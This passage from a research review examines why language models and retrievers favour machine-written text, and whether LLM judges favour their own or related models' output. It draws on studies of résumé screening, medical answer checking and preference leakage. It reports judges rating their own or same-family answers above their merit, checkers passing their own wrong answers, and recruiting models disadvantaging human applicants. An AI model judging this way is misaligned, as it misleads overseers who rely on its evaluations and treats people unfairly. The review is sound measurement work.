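| Contriever | Wikipedia | +17.7% | −22.6% |
| E5 | Abstracts | −117.2% | −37.7% |
| E5 | Wikipedia | +51.0% | −17.2% |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | Abstracts | −11.3% | −75.9% |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | Wikipedia | −95.6% | +7.4% |
| AugTriever Hybrid All | Abstracts | +8.4% | −71.4% |
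| AugTriever Hybrid All | Wikipedia | −91.3% | −5.3% |

Half of the eight results favored human text before training on MS MARCO, and seven favored machine text afterward. But three results moved toward human text, so Xion and Nejdl's conclusion that this training "consistently" shifts rankings toward machine text is too strong.

Some of the retrained models had also become poor at searching. Before the training, AugTriever TQGen+ ranked a relevant passage first for 138 of 300 queries. Afterwards it did so for only 29, with a machine-written passage first for 20 and a human-written one for 9. Its −75.9% is based on those 29 queries. Contriever, for which Xion and Nejdl used a publicly available trained version, stayed accurate and gives the clearest evidence.

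Their other experiment is more convincing. Using the same settings, they trained one copy of each retriever on the human passages from a collection and another on Llama 2's rewrites of them. Contriever's relative difference on the Wikipedia collection was +96.4% after training on human passages and −49.7% after training on the rewrites. The size of the effect varied a lot, but for all four retrievers and both collections, the copy trained on rewrites ranked machine text more favorably than the copy trained on human text. Since only the authorship of the training passages differed, this is direct evidence that training data can cause source bias.

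It doesn't explain why the effect appears with MS MARCO, though, since that collection dates from 2016, before chatbots could have written much of it. Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to the passages labeled relevant in MS MARCO, which have lower perplexity than the rest and use slightly rarer, more specific words. A plausible reason is that people can more easily see that a clear and specific passage answers a question. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to associate these features with relevance will score machine text higher, even if it has never seen any.

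They tested this by changing which passages the retriever learns to reject. A retriever learns to tell a relevant passage from others that don't answer the query. When those others come from the collection at large, they tend to be less polished than the relevant passage, so the retriever can use polish to tell them apart. Polish doesn't help when the others are passages that people labeled relevant to a different query, because those are about as polished as the right answer.

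Huang and colleagues subtracted the machine-written share of the top five search results from the human-written share, giving more weight to higher ranks. The difference runs from −1, when all five results are machine-written, to +1, when all five are human-written. Averaged over 14 datasets, it was −0.109 when the rejected passages came only from the wider collection, −0.023 when they came only from passages relevant to other queries, and −0.097 when they came from a mixture of the two.

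Removing most of the stylistic contrast from the training data therefore removed most of the bias. However, the least biased retriever was also less accurate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the rejected passages alters more than their style, including how hard they are to distinguish from the right answer. They describe relevance training as a plausible contributor to the bias, not the only cause.

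Length doesn't explain the preference either. The machine passages in Huang and colleagues' main test were often shorter than the human ones, but retrievers trained on relevance labels still favored machine text after the team lengthened those passages.

Perplexity has a smaller role in this account. It is one of several features that help to identify relevant passages in the training data, and a retriever may rely on others. That could explain a negative result from Xion and Nejdl, who measured how often a retriever gave the higher score to the passage it could predict better. If retrievers relied on predictability, this should happen well over half the time, but the rate stayed close to 50%, and for Contriever on the abstracts it was only 42%. The measurement may be unreliable, however, because Xion and Nejdl calculated perplexity by attaching BERT's original word-prediction layer to a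 network that further training had altered, and the two may no longer have been fully compatible.

### What raters reward

Chatbots don't learn from relevance labels, but many learn from something similar. Developers collect pairs of answers, have people or other models pick the better one, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The usual formula is

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

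where *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

Suppose raters pick the more neatly organized of two answers 60% of the time when both are equally good in substance. The formula then gives neatness a bonus of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4 points. A chatbot trained to maximize the score may learn to organize nearly every answer neatly, even though raters preferred this only slightly more often than not. The same could happen with fluency or length.

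Raters like some of these qualities. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had people compare scientific texts with versions a language model had tried to improve. The raters tended to prefer the model's versions, especially for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. A reward model trained on ratings like these would learn to score machine revisions higher. If the raters are LLMs, any preference they already have for machine prose could pass into the next model.

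This explains how a chatbot learns to write in a certain style, but not why it chooses that style when someone else has written the text. Training may make the style more predictable to the model, in which case the preference would again come from familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues point out that training on preferred dialogues lowers a model's perplexity for text of that kind. Alternatively, a chatbot may learn a general standard of good writing and apply it to whatever it reads.

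LLM judges often reward length, as Zarei and colleagues found with news summaries, but that doesn't show where the preference came from. A researcher could investigate this by giving a model the same pairs of texts before and after preference training, or by training two copies on raters with different tastes, as Xion and Nejdl did with different passages. So far, the explanation for chatbots' preference relies on what raters like and on an analogy with retrievers, so it is plausible but much less well supported than the findings about retrievers.

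### Better writing

Models may also choose machine text because it is better. The raters who preferred machine-revised scientific text for its clarity may have been right, and models that chose the same versions may have judged well. But given the human baseline, quality is a poor explanation for models' choices among product listings, and Dai and colleagues' raters saw little difference between passages that retrievers ranked far apart.

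Fiction is harder to judge because readers disagree. According to *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which reviews earlier comparisons, lay readers often prefer AI writing, but in some studies experts consistently favor human writing.

Even so, some models' ratings are hard to defend as judgments of quality. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and an LLM judge rated unlabeled stories on 11 aspects of creativity. Unlike the human raters, the judge strongly favored the AI stories. Different models had written these stories, yet the judge gave every one a perfect score for originality, value and several other qualities, so those scores don't distinguish good AI stories from bad ones.

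Text that is easy for a model to predict may still be hard for people to read. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) summarizes research that describes machine prose as coherent and grammatical, with a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences than human prose. But *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) cites research that finds it dense and full of nouns, and notes widespread complaints that it is hard to follow. The two descriptions may apply to different models or kinds of text. Where the second description holds, a model could find the text predictable while a person finds it hard to read, and they would then disagree about whether the machine or human version is better.

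### Missing signs of identity

Laurito and colleagues suggest that social prejudice explains part of the preference, citing earlier research in which language models made racist decisions about people based on their dialect. If a model rates a seller's listing lower because of the seller's dialect, it will choose the machine-written version even if it has no preference for machine prose itself.

Unlike the other explanations, this one implies that models should choose the machine version more often when the human writer belongs to a group that faces discrimination, and hardly more often than people do when the human text contains no social clues. A researcher could also add such clues to machine text, keeping its structure and content the same, and see whether the machine text's advantage disappears. Laurito and colleagues didn't run these tests and list the question for future research.

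Prejudice of this kind is unlikely to explain all of the bias in search. Retrievers rank machine rewrites of scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages above the originals, even though these texts usually reveal little about their writers, except perhaps whether English is their first language. Prejudice could matter more for classified advertisements, which sellers write in their own words. Laurito and colleagues found the largest gap between models and people for these advertisements, but this could also be because machine and human advertisements differ more in style than machine and human versions of the other texts do.

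### The halo effect

Laurito and colleagues suspect a halo effect, the psychological term for when one good quality improves someone's opinion of unrelated qualities. For example, people may assume that an attractive person is also competent. Here, a model that favored the description of a kettle would also rate the kettle itself more highly.

A halo effect is compatible with familiarity or learned taste. Either of those would explain why a model responds well to machine-written prose, and the halo effect would explain why that response changes its choice of product. The alternative to a halo effect is what Laurito and colleagues call a "brute" preference, in which the model chooses the option with machine-written prose without rating the product any higher. They consider both the halo effect and the brute preference to be faults, since the user asked for the better product.

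Their data can't distinguish a halo effect from a brute preference, because they recorded only which option each model chose. A researcher could test this by showing a model one listing at a time and asking how long the kettle is likely to last or how much it is worth. A halo effect would raise the estimates for the machine-written listing, whereas with a brute preference both listings would get about the same estimates, though the model would still pick the machine-written one when it saw both.

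## Whether a model favors its own text

Language models may prefer machine-written text in general, but a model might also have a narrower preference for its own text. For example, if models share the same preferences, a job applicant screened by a model gains about as much from any good chatbot as from the one the employer uses. But if each model favors its own text, the applicant does best to guess which model the employer uses and write with that one.

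A judge model shows self-preference when it favors its own output more than the output's quality, or its appeal to other judges, can explain. Early studies mostly measured how often a judge chose its own text. Later studies controlled for other explanations and usually found much less self-preference.

### Recognition and preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examined whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarized articles from two news collections. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, it had to choose the better summary and identify its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models tended to rate their own summaries as better, most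 strongly when the alternative was written by a person.

Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After training on examples from 500 articles, both models exceeded 90% accuracy. As a model got better at recognizing its own summaries, its preference for them rose roughly linearly. The researchers called this initial evidence that recognition causes preference, but said the correlation alone could not prove it.

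A simpler possibility is that a model trained to pick its own summary in reply to one question carried the habit over to the other, since both prompts showed two summaries and asked for a "1" or a "2". The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and the results for these models fell on the same line. That makes a side effect of training in general less likely, but it doesn't rule out a carried-over habit.

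They also had no independent measure of which summaries were better. As indirect evidence, they added up how often two models each chose their own summaries. If GPT-4 chooses its own summary over Llama 2's 80% of the time, a Llama 2 with the same standards would choose its own 20% of the time, for a total of 100%. The actual totals were higher, which suggested that for some pairs, each model preferred its own summary. But a poor judge can also raise the total. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries swapped places. A judge that always chooses by position picks its own summary half the time, which would make the total in this example 130% (80% plus 50%) even if neither model favored itself.

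Later tests found no reliable self-recognition. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), which was inspired by banks' security questions, ten models wrote questions whose answers were supposed to reveal which model had replied. All ten then answered the questions, and each had to find its own answer among two, three or five. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but this is weak evidence of recognition because GPT-3.5 also mostly picked Claude's answer, choosing its own only about 30% of the time.

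When Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred, instead of which they had written, the overall pattern stayed the same. The models seemed to answer the authorship question by judging quality, which would make "recognition" correlate with preference even if neither caused the other.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a tenth of the texts. When asked to pick a text's author from a list of the ten, the models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For texts of about 500 words, they named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often linked good writing with these two families.

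Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written a given text. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% accuracy on short texts and 72% on long ones.

A model's answer when asked whether it wrote a text may understate its ability to recognize its own writing. In one case, GPT-5 leaned toward "no" because claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". Some models in the security-question test also exceeded 90% accuracy on particular questions, often because of distinctive refusals, opening phrases or formatting. A model could also favor its own text without recognizing it, for instance because that text is especially predictable to it.

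### Separating the model's own text from machine text

The experiment by Laurito and colleagues allows a test that doesn't depend on recognition, because the same five models wrote the texts and chose between them. Żatuchin used this feature in the October 2026 re-analysis. The analysis splits each win share into parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ*[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the win share of generator *i*'s text when selector *j* compares it with human text, and *μ* is the general level. The generator effect *a*ᵢ measures how much all selectors favor that generator's text, and the selector effect *b*ⱼ measures how much that selector favors machine text. The bracket equals 1 when the generator and selector are the same model and 0 otherwise, so *γ* is the own-model premium. The last term, *e*ᵢⱼ, is the residual.

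The following invented example has three models.

| Text by | Model A selects | Model B selects | Model C selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 91% | 80% | 75% |
| Model B | 75% | 76% | 65% |
| Model C | 65% | 60% | 61% |

Models A and C favor their own text by the same amount, 6 percentage points, although their raw rates differ widely. A chooses its own text 91% of the time, while C chooses its own 61% of the time and A's 75% of the time. Every selector tends to choose A's text, and A chooses machine text more often than the other models do. These two effects alone would lead A to choose its own text 85% of the time, and the same reasoning gives 55% for C.

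In a complete table like this one, *γ* is the average of the diagonal cells, where a model judges its own text, minus the average of the other cells. The diagonal averages 76% and the rest 70%, so *γ* is 6 percentage points. A generator's popularity or a selector's general leaning can't distort this result, because each generator and each selector appears in one of the three diagonal cells and two of the six others, and so shifts both averages equally.

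Żatuchin used a permutation test to check whether chance could produce such a premium. The test recalculates the premium after mismatching the models, for example by counting B's choices as "own" for A's text and A's choices as "own" for B's text. The three models in the example can be matched in six ways. The true matching gives 6 points, and the other five give 0 or −3. The *p*-value is the share of matchings that give a premium at least as large as the true one, here 1/6, or 0.17. This is the smallest *p*-value possible with three models, so even a perfectly clean premium can't be statistically convincing. Five models can be matched in 120 ways, which lowers the smallest possible *p*-value to 1/120, or 0.008.

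Żatuchin's results for the real data were as follows.

| Text | Own text | Other models' text | Premium in points | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | 0.24 |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +1.9 | 0.14 |

The combined premium is small, at 1.9 percentage points, and 17 of the 120 matchings equaled or exceeded it. The generator's own model chose its text more often than any other selector did in only 4 of the 15 combinations of generator and text type, and chance would give about 3. Any own-model premium is small compared with the models' shared preference for machine-generated text.

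A result that isn't significant can mean that the experiment was too small, so Żatuchin calculated how large a premium this one could have detected. It had a 97% chance of detecting a combined premium of 5 points. The upper bound on the true premium is about 4 points, so a premium of 2 or 3 points remains possible. The film data are much weaker evidence because they had only a 42% chance of detecting a 5-point premium.

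Position bias distorted the raw comparison between a model's own product listings and those of other models. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position for 72% of the items when one of the listings was its own, but for 26% when the listing came from another model. It therefore seemed to favor its own listings 19.5 points less than other models' listings. Among the items it decided by content, it favored its own listings 1.9 points more. Counting only such items also reduced Mixtral's apparent preference for its own product listings from 12 points to 0.2.

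Żatuchin has a disclosed business interest in whether AI systems share one taste. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how those systems describe brands, and the answer affects what the company can offer. The counts are public and the main calculation is simple, so other researchers can check it. The conclusion doesn't extend to judges that score open-ended answers.

Żatuchin applied the same test to a table from *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, a 2024 paper by Tan and colleagues, and got a very different result. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. Bias toward the generated passage was 0.148 higher when the model answering the question had written it. The *p*-value was 0.042, or 1/24, the lowest possible with four models.

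In that experiment, however, a model's own passage also repeated what the model had learned in training. Suppose a model has learned the wrong opening date for a bridge, 1930. Its passage will give that date, and when it later has to choose between 1930 and the date in a retrieved passage, it may choose 1930 because that matches what it learned. It might choose 1930 just as often if another model's passage made the same mistake. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, only the film summaries were written from the generators' memory, and films also had the largest premium. If that premium is more than noise, some of it could arise because the generators and the models choosing between summaries had learned the same things about the films.

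### Good answers and bad judges

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should choose its own answers more often. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, allowed for this by having three other models compare the same answers. The majority verdict served as a "gold judgment", and the measure of self-preference was

self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for those answers

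Subtracting the gold judges' win rate from the one a model gives itself can reverse a conclusion about bias. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's, but the gold judges gave them 54.5%, so Qwen underrated them by 2.2 points. Without the gold judges, Qwen would have seemed slightly biased toward itself, because Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The gold judges are models too, but a check against people was fairly reassuring. On 100 pairs, people gave one model a win rate of 63% and the gold judges gave it 66%, although the people and the judges agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs.

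Some of the remaining self-preference probably came from the judges responding to their own usual style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same style, leaving most of the content unchanged. When that style was meant to be attractive, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. With a humorous style, the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4 points to 5.9.

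Self-preference also seemed to shrink as models grew, from 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. But poor judging could produce the same pattern. Suppose a tiny model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time against a much larger model's. If the tiny model can't tell good answers from bad and chooses at random, it will pick its own 50% of the time. Its self-preference score will then be 42 points, even though it has no preference for its own answers.

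Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied self-preference in mathematics, factual questions and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In pairs with one right and one wrong answer, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics answer, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

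Both figures can be true because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a model has the right answer in 95 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five. Its choice is then correct in 95 of the 99 cases where it picks its own answer, or 96%, but it also picks its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is wrong. That is a serious weakness in a model meant to check its own work, though it needn't come from a preference for its own text. A model that wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia will prefer any answer that gives Sydney, whoever wrote it.

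Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this directly. They took cases in which a judge's own answer was worse than the alternative and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. They then calculated

self-preference = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer

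Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers to factual questions with a probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. The rate for other models' wrong answers served as a new baseline for measuring self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant after it was subtracted.

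Roytburg and colleagues re-examined data that included the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' weaker summaries. This result calls for some caution because GPT-5 decided which summaries were weaker, and two summaries can both be worse than a third by very different margins. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for models to favor their own text.

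Some self-preference remained. On the factual questions, it fell from 62 points to 19 for Qwen2.5-72B and from 65 to 23 for Llama 3.3 70B. Results were similar overall, though noisier, when the comparison was limited to other models' answers with the *same* mistake, so a shared false belief is unlikely to explain all of the remaining preference.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) also found that some self-preference remained after accounting for whether answers were correct. Models checked answers to questions about medical images, and the researchers compared how each checker treated its own answers and other models' answers, separately for right and wrong ones. On average, checkers favored their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong, which is especially bad for a safety check because its purpose is to catch errors.

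### The résumé experiment

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) claim that models screening job applicants favor résumé summaries they wrote themselves. The researchers started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had posted before chatbots were common. They removed the short opening summary of the applicant's experience and aims, then had each of nine models write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé. Each model then acted as a recruiter and chose between its own summary and either the applicant's or another model's.

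In the June 2026 version of the paper, eight of the nine models favored their own summaries over the human-written ones. After adjusting for features such as length, vocabulary and tone, the five larger models with the strongest effects had self-preference scores of 67% to 82%. Each score is the gap between two selection rates, so GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The smallest model, which has a billion parameters, had no significant preference.

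Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. In each round, they gave the recruiting model ten summaries of five applicants from one occupation, with a human-written and a machine-written version for each applicant. The model had to choose four. Over 30 rounds in each of 24 occupations, machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the automotive trade.

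Some of this preference may be reasonable. The recruiting model saw only the summaries, and the machine versions drew on the whole résumé. In one example, the applicant's summary lists a "friendly and outgoing attitude" and skill at solving network problems. GPT-4o's version includes a university degree, fluency in two languages, and work as a teacher and nursing aide. A human recruiter who saw only these two summaries might well choose GPT-4o's.

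Xu and colleagues addressed this in a second version of the experiment, where the models could only polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing facts. Most of the larger models still strongly favored the machine-polished versions. In the regression results, GPT-4o's adjusted score fell from 82% to about 49%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79% to about 69%. The missing facts therefore seem to explain some, but far from all, of the original preference. In a smaller check with human raters, three models chose their own summaries even when the raters thought the applicants' were better.

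This is good evidence that models favor machine-written summaries over human ones, but weak evidence that they favor *their own*. Xu and colleagues had each model compare only its own summaries with the human ones, which corresponds to the diagonal of Żatuchin's table. GPT-4o, for example, never compared *DeepSeek's* summaries with the human ones. The shortlist has the same limitation, because the recruiting model wrote all the machine summaries. Applicants who used that model did better than applicants who used none, but they might have done just as well with a different model.

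The comparisons between two machine summaries are more informative, and their results are mixed. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 28 points, but this is weak evidence of self-preference because GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek's summaries, by 39 points. The polished summaries showed a similar pattern. After adjustment, Llama preferred its own versions to GPT-4o's by about 33 points, and GPT-4o also preferred Llama's, by about 25.

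Other pairs of models may show self-preference. DeepSeek preferred its original summaries to Llama's by 69 points, while Llama preferred DeepSeek's by only 7. But Llama had little preference in either of its comparisons of original summaries, so it may have been less sensitive to differences between them. There were too few human ratings to settle the question, since each comparison had only three raters, with 30 pairs each. For Llama against GPT-4o, the estimated self-preference was 13%, with a confidence interval from −22% to 47%.

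### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "self-preference" for different quantities. For example, a selector might choose its own text over human text 91% of the time and other models' text over human text 89% of the time. Its self-preference would be 82 points by Xu and colleagues' measure and 2 points by Żatuchin's. Both calculations are correct, but only Żatuchin's isolates a preference for the model's own text.

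The task also matters, because style can influence the verdict more when a request is open-ended than when it has a checkable answer. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, offered models corrections to their own drafts after a program had confirmed that the corrections were good. The models accepted these about as readily as a model that hadn't written the draft. The rates differed by 5 points, which is within the range of chance, although the experiment couldn't exclude an effect of up to about 13 points. According to Żatuchin's literature review, a 2025 paper by Chen, Jin and colleagues, *LLMs Are Biased Evaluators but Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found a similar contrast. Models favored their own passages when the prompt was about style, but not when they had to use the passages to answer factual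 questions.

Models also differ from one another, so a study of three or four can easily get an unrepresentative result. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers that two strong models had scored almost equally. According to Żatuchin, eight of their 20 judges favored their own answers and nine favored other models' answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found the same variety in newer models. Before any adjustment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored their own output higher than other models' output, and Grok 4.3 scored its own lower. After the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's severity, the self-preference disappeared on three of the four scoring criteria.

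Whether an analysis finds an own-model effect can depend on the statistical method. Żatuchin also ran a more conventional analysis of the data from Laurito and colleagues, treating the 21,828 individual choices as the evidence instead of the 75 combinations of generator, selector and text type. This analysis found a highly significant own-model effect, more than three standard errors from zero. But the results varied about four times as much between combinations as chance in the individual choices could explain. Some selectors choose a particular generator's text more or less often than average, for reasons that may have nothing to do with self-preference. With only five models, a few such deviations where the generator and selector are the same model can look like a general own-model effect.

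The fix for this is to test more models rather than collect more choices from the same ones. Żatuchin estimates that a new study with five models and 3,000 choices per combination would have an 85% chance of detecting a 5-point premium. Eight models with only 200 choices per combination would do slightly better. Repeating the résumé experiment with more models, and having each compare every other model's summaries with the human ones, would show whether an applicant gains anything by using the employer's model.

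## Favoritism toward related models and reliance on one model family

A developer worried about self-preference can use a different model as the judge. For example, GPT-4 Turbo could score answers written by GPT-4o. But OpenAI made both models and probably trained them on much of the same data, so the judge may still favor GPT-4o's answers. This would be same-family preference, a judge's tendency to favor output from other models in its own family.

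### Separating family from quality

Researchers measuring same-family preference have to exclude every case in which a judge scores its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models, two per family, ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. But one of those two answers was the judge's own. A judge that ranked its own answer 2.54 positions higher and treated the other model's answer neutrally would produce the same average, so the figure can't separate family preference from self-preference.

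Differences in answer quality can also be mistaken for favoritism. Awuni and colleagues dealt with both problems in an experiment with four families of open models, in which no model judged its own answers. On 194 prompts, each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders. Counting ties as half a win, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 62.0% and the other families' answers an average of 46.0%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%. The Qwen judge seems to favor its own family by 16 points, and the Yi judge seems to show almost no favoritism.

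However, the other judges also liked Qwen's answers and disliked Yi's. The fairer comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge:

same-family lift = win rate from the family's own judge − average win rate from the other judges

| Family that wrote the answers | Own family's judge | Other judges | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
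| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The lifts, which come from unrounded win rates, are the same for Qwen and Yi, and they average 6.7 points across the four families. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot ranking that relies on an LLM judge, adjacent models are typically about 1 point apart. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but a lift of this size could plausibly change such a ranking.

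Awuni and colleagues also had people compare some of the answers without knowing which model had written them. Taking these human verdicts into account didn't reduce the effect, as it should have if the judges were just better at recognizing good answers from their own family. This check is imperfect because the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs, and each reversed pair counted as a tie, which pulls the lift toward zero. The lift was 21.1 points among consistent verdicts alone, but dropping the others also changes the mix of judges and questions. Removing the Qwen judge, however, reduced the average lift from 6.7 points to 3.7.

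Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Ten physicians and nine models marked short answers that five models gave to 3,800 German medical exam questions. For six pairs of related models, the researchers compared the marks one model gave the other's answers with the average marks unrelated models gave the same answers. The related model was more generous in five pairs, by 4.0 to 11.5 percentage points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 6.2 points harsher on answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

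Some of the judges were competent by the physicians' standard. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians did. But the bias calculation doesn't use the physicians' marks, so a judge could look biased because it recognized correct answers that other models wrongly rejected. A judge that was lenient toward all models would also seem to favor related ones. Leniency can't have this effect in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, because the judge has to pick the better of two answers.

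Only some model families show this favoritism. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to output from other models in their family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, reports that Qwen-based judges favored one another in 9 of 12 combinations. Żatuchin reports no same-vendor preference in the data of Laurito and colleagues, but those data include only one pair of models from the same vendor, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they were unlikely to reveal one.

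### Preference leakage

Models from different companies can also be related through their training data, because developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a judge favors a "student" model trained on answers from the judge or a related model, a bias the paper calls preference leakage.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained three copies of a small Mistral model, one on each set of answers, and did the same with a Qwen model. They chose versions of Mistral and Qwen that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because other chatbots' answers were less likely to have influenced those versions. The three large models then judged the six trained models' answers to new questions.

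The preference leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on their two students. For each student,

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average of the two judges' win rates) ÷ that average

The score is the mean of the two students' excesses. For example, suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges, but 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is higher by 10 points, or 20% of the average, so the excess is 20%. The excess for Gemini's student is also 20%, so the score is 20%.

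| Judges, each with its own student | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A high score doesn't establish that both judges favor their students. If GPT-4o chose each student half the time and Gemini chose its own student 75% of the time, the score would be 27%. Both pairs with high scores include Gemini, so one explanation is that Gemini's preferences differ from those of the other two judges. The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama may mean only that these two judges prefer the same outputs, including those of each other's students.

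Li and colleagues also tested judges less closely related to the models that wrote the training data. When they replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges with the closely related GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the score for the Mistral students fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it fell to 2.8%. More distantly related judges seem to have weaker preferences, although the older models may also have been less able to tell the students apart.

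The bias persisted when a student wrote the training data for another student. The original judges' scores for these second-generation students were 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions of the experiment, nearly as high as for the first generation. Developers seldom disclose all the sources of their training data, so a user could easily choose a judge from an apparently unrelated company without knowing about such a connection.

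The judges didn't seem to recognize their own students' answers. Their accuracy at identifying them ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. However, a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their teachers. Much of this seems to be style. When Li and colleagues had another model neutralize the style of the answers, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

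### Shared errors without favoritism

Two models can miss the same error without either favoring the other. If both mistake Sydney for the capital of Australia, each will accept that answer from any source, including the other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT judge may pass errors in a GPT model's clinical text because the two models share gaps in knowledge. Rewriting the text in a different style might remove a bias toward familiar prose, but the judge would still miss the errors.

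Model monoculture occurs when many systems depend on one model or model family and so share the same errors. The idea comes from a 2021 paper on "algorithmic monoculture" by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when everyone uses it, because they then make the same mistakes. In software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the case where models from one line write a program, defend it and test it. The model that writes the program introduces flaws that the defending model misses and the testing model never checks for.

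Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and a fault gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, an average of one fault in 1,000 gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same faults, 100 in 1,000 get through, the same as with one reviewer.

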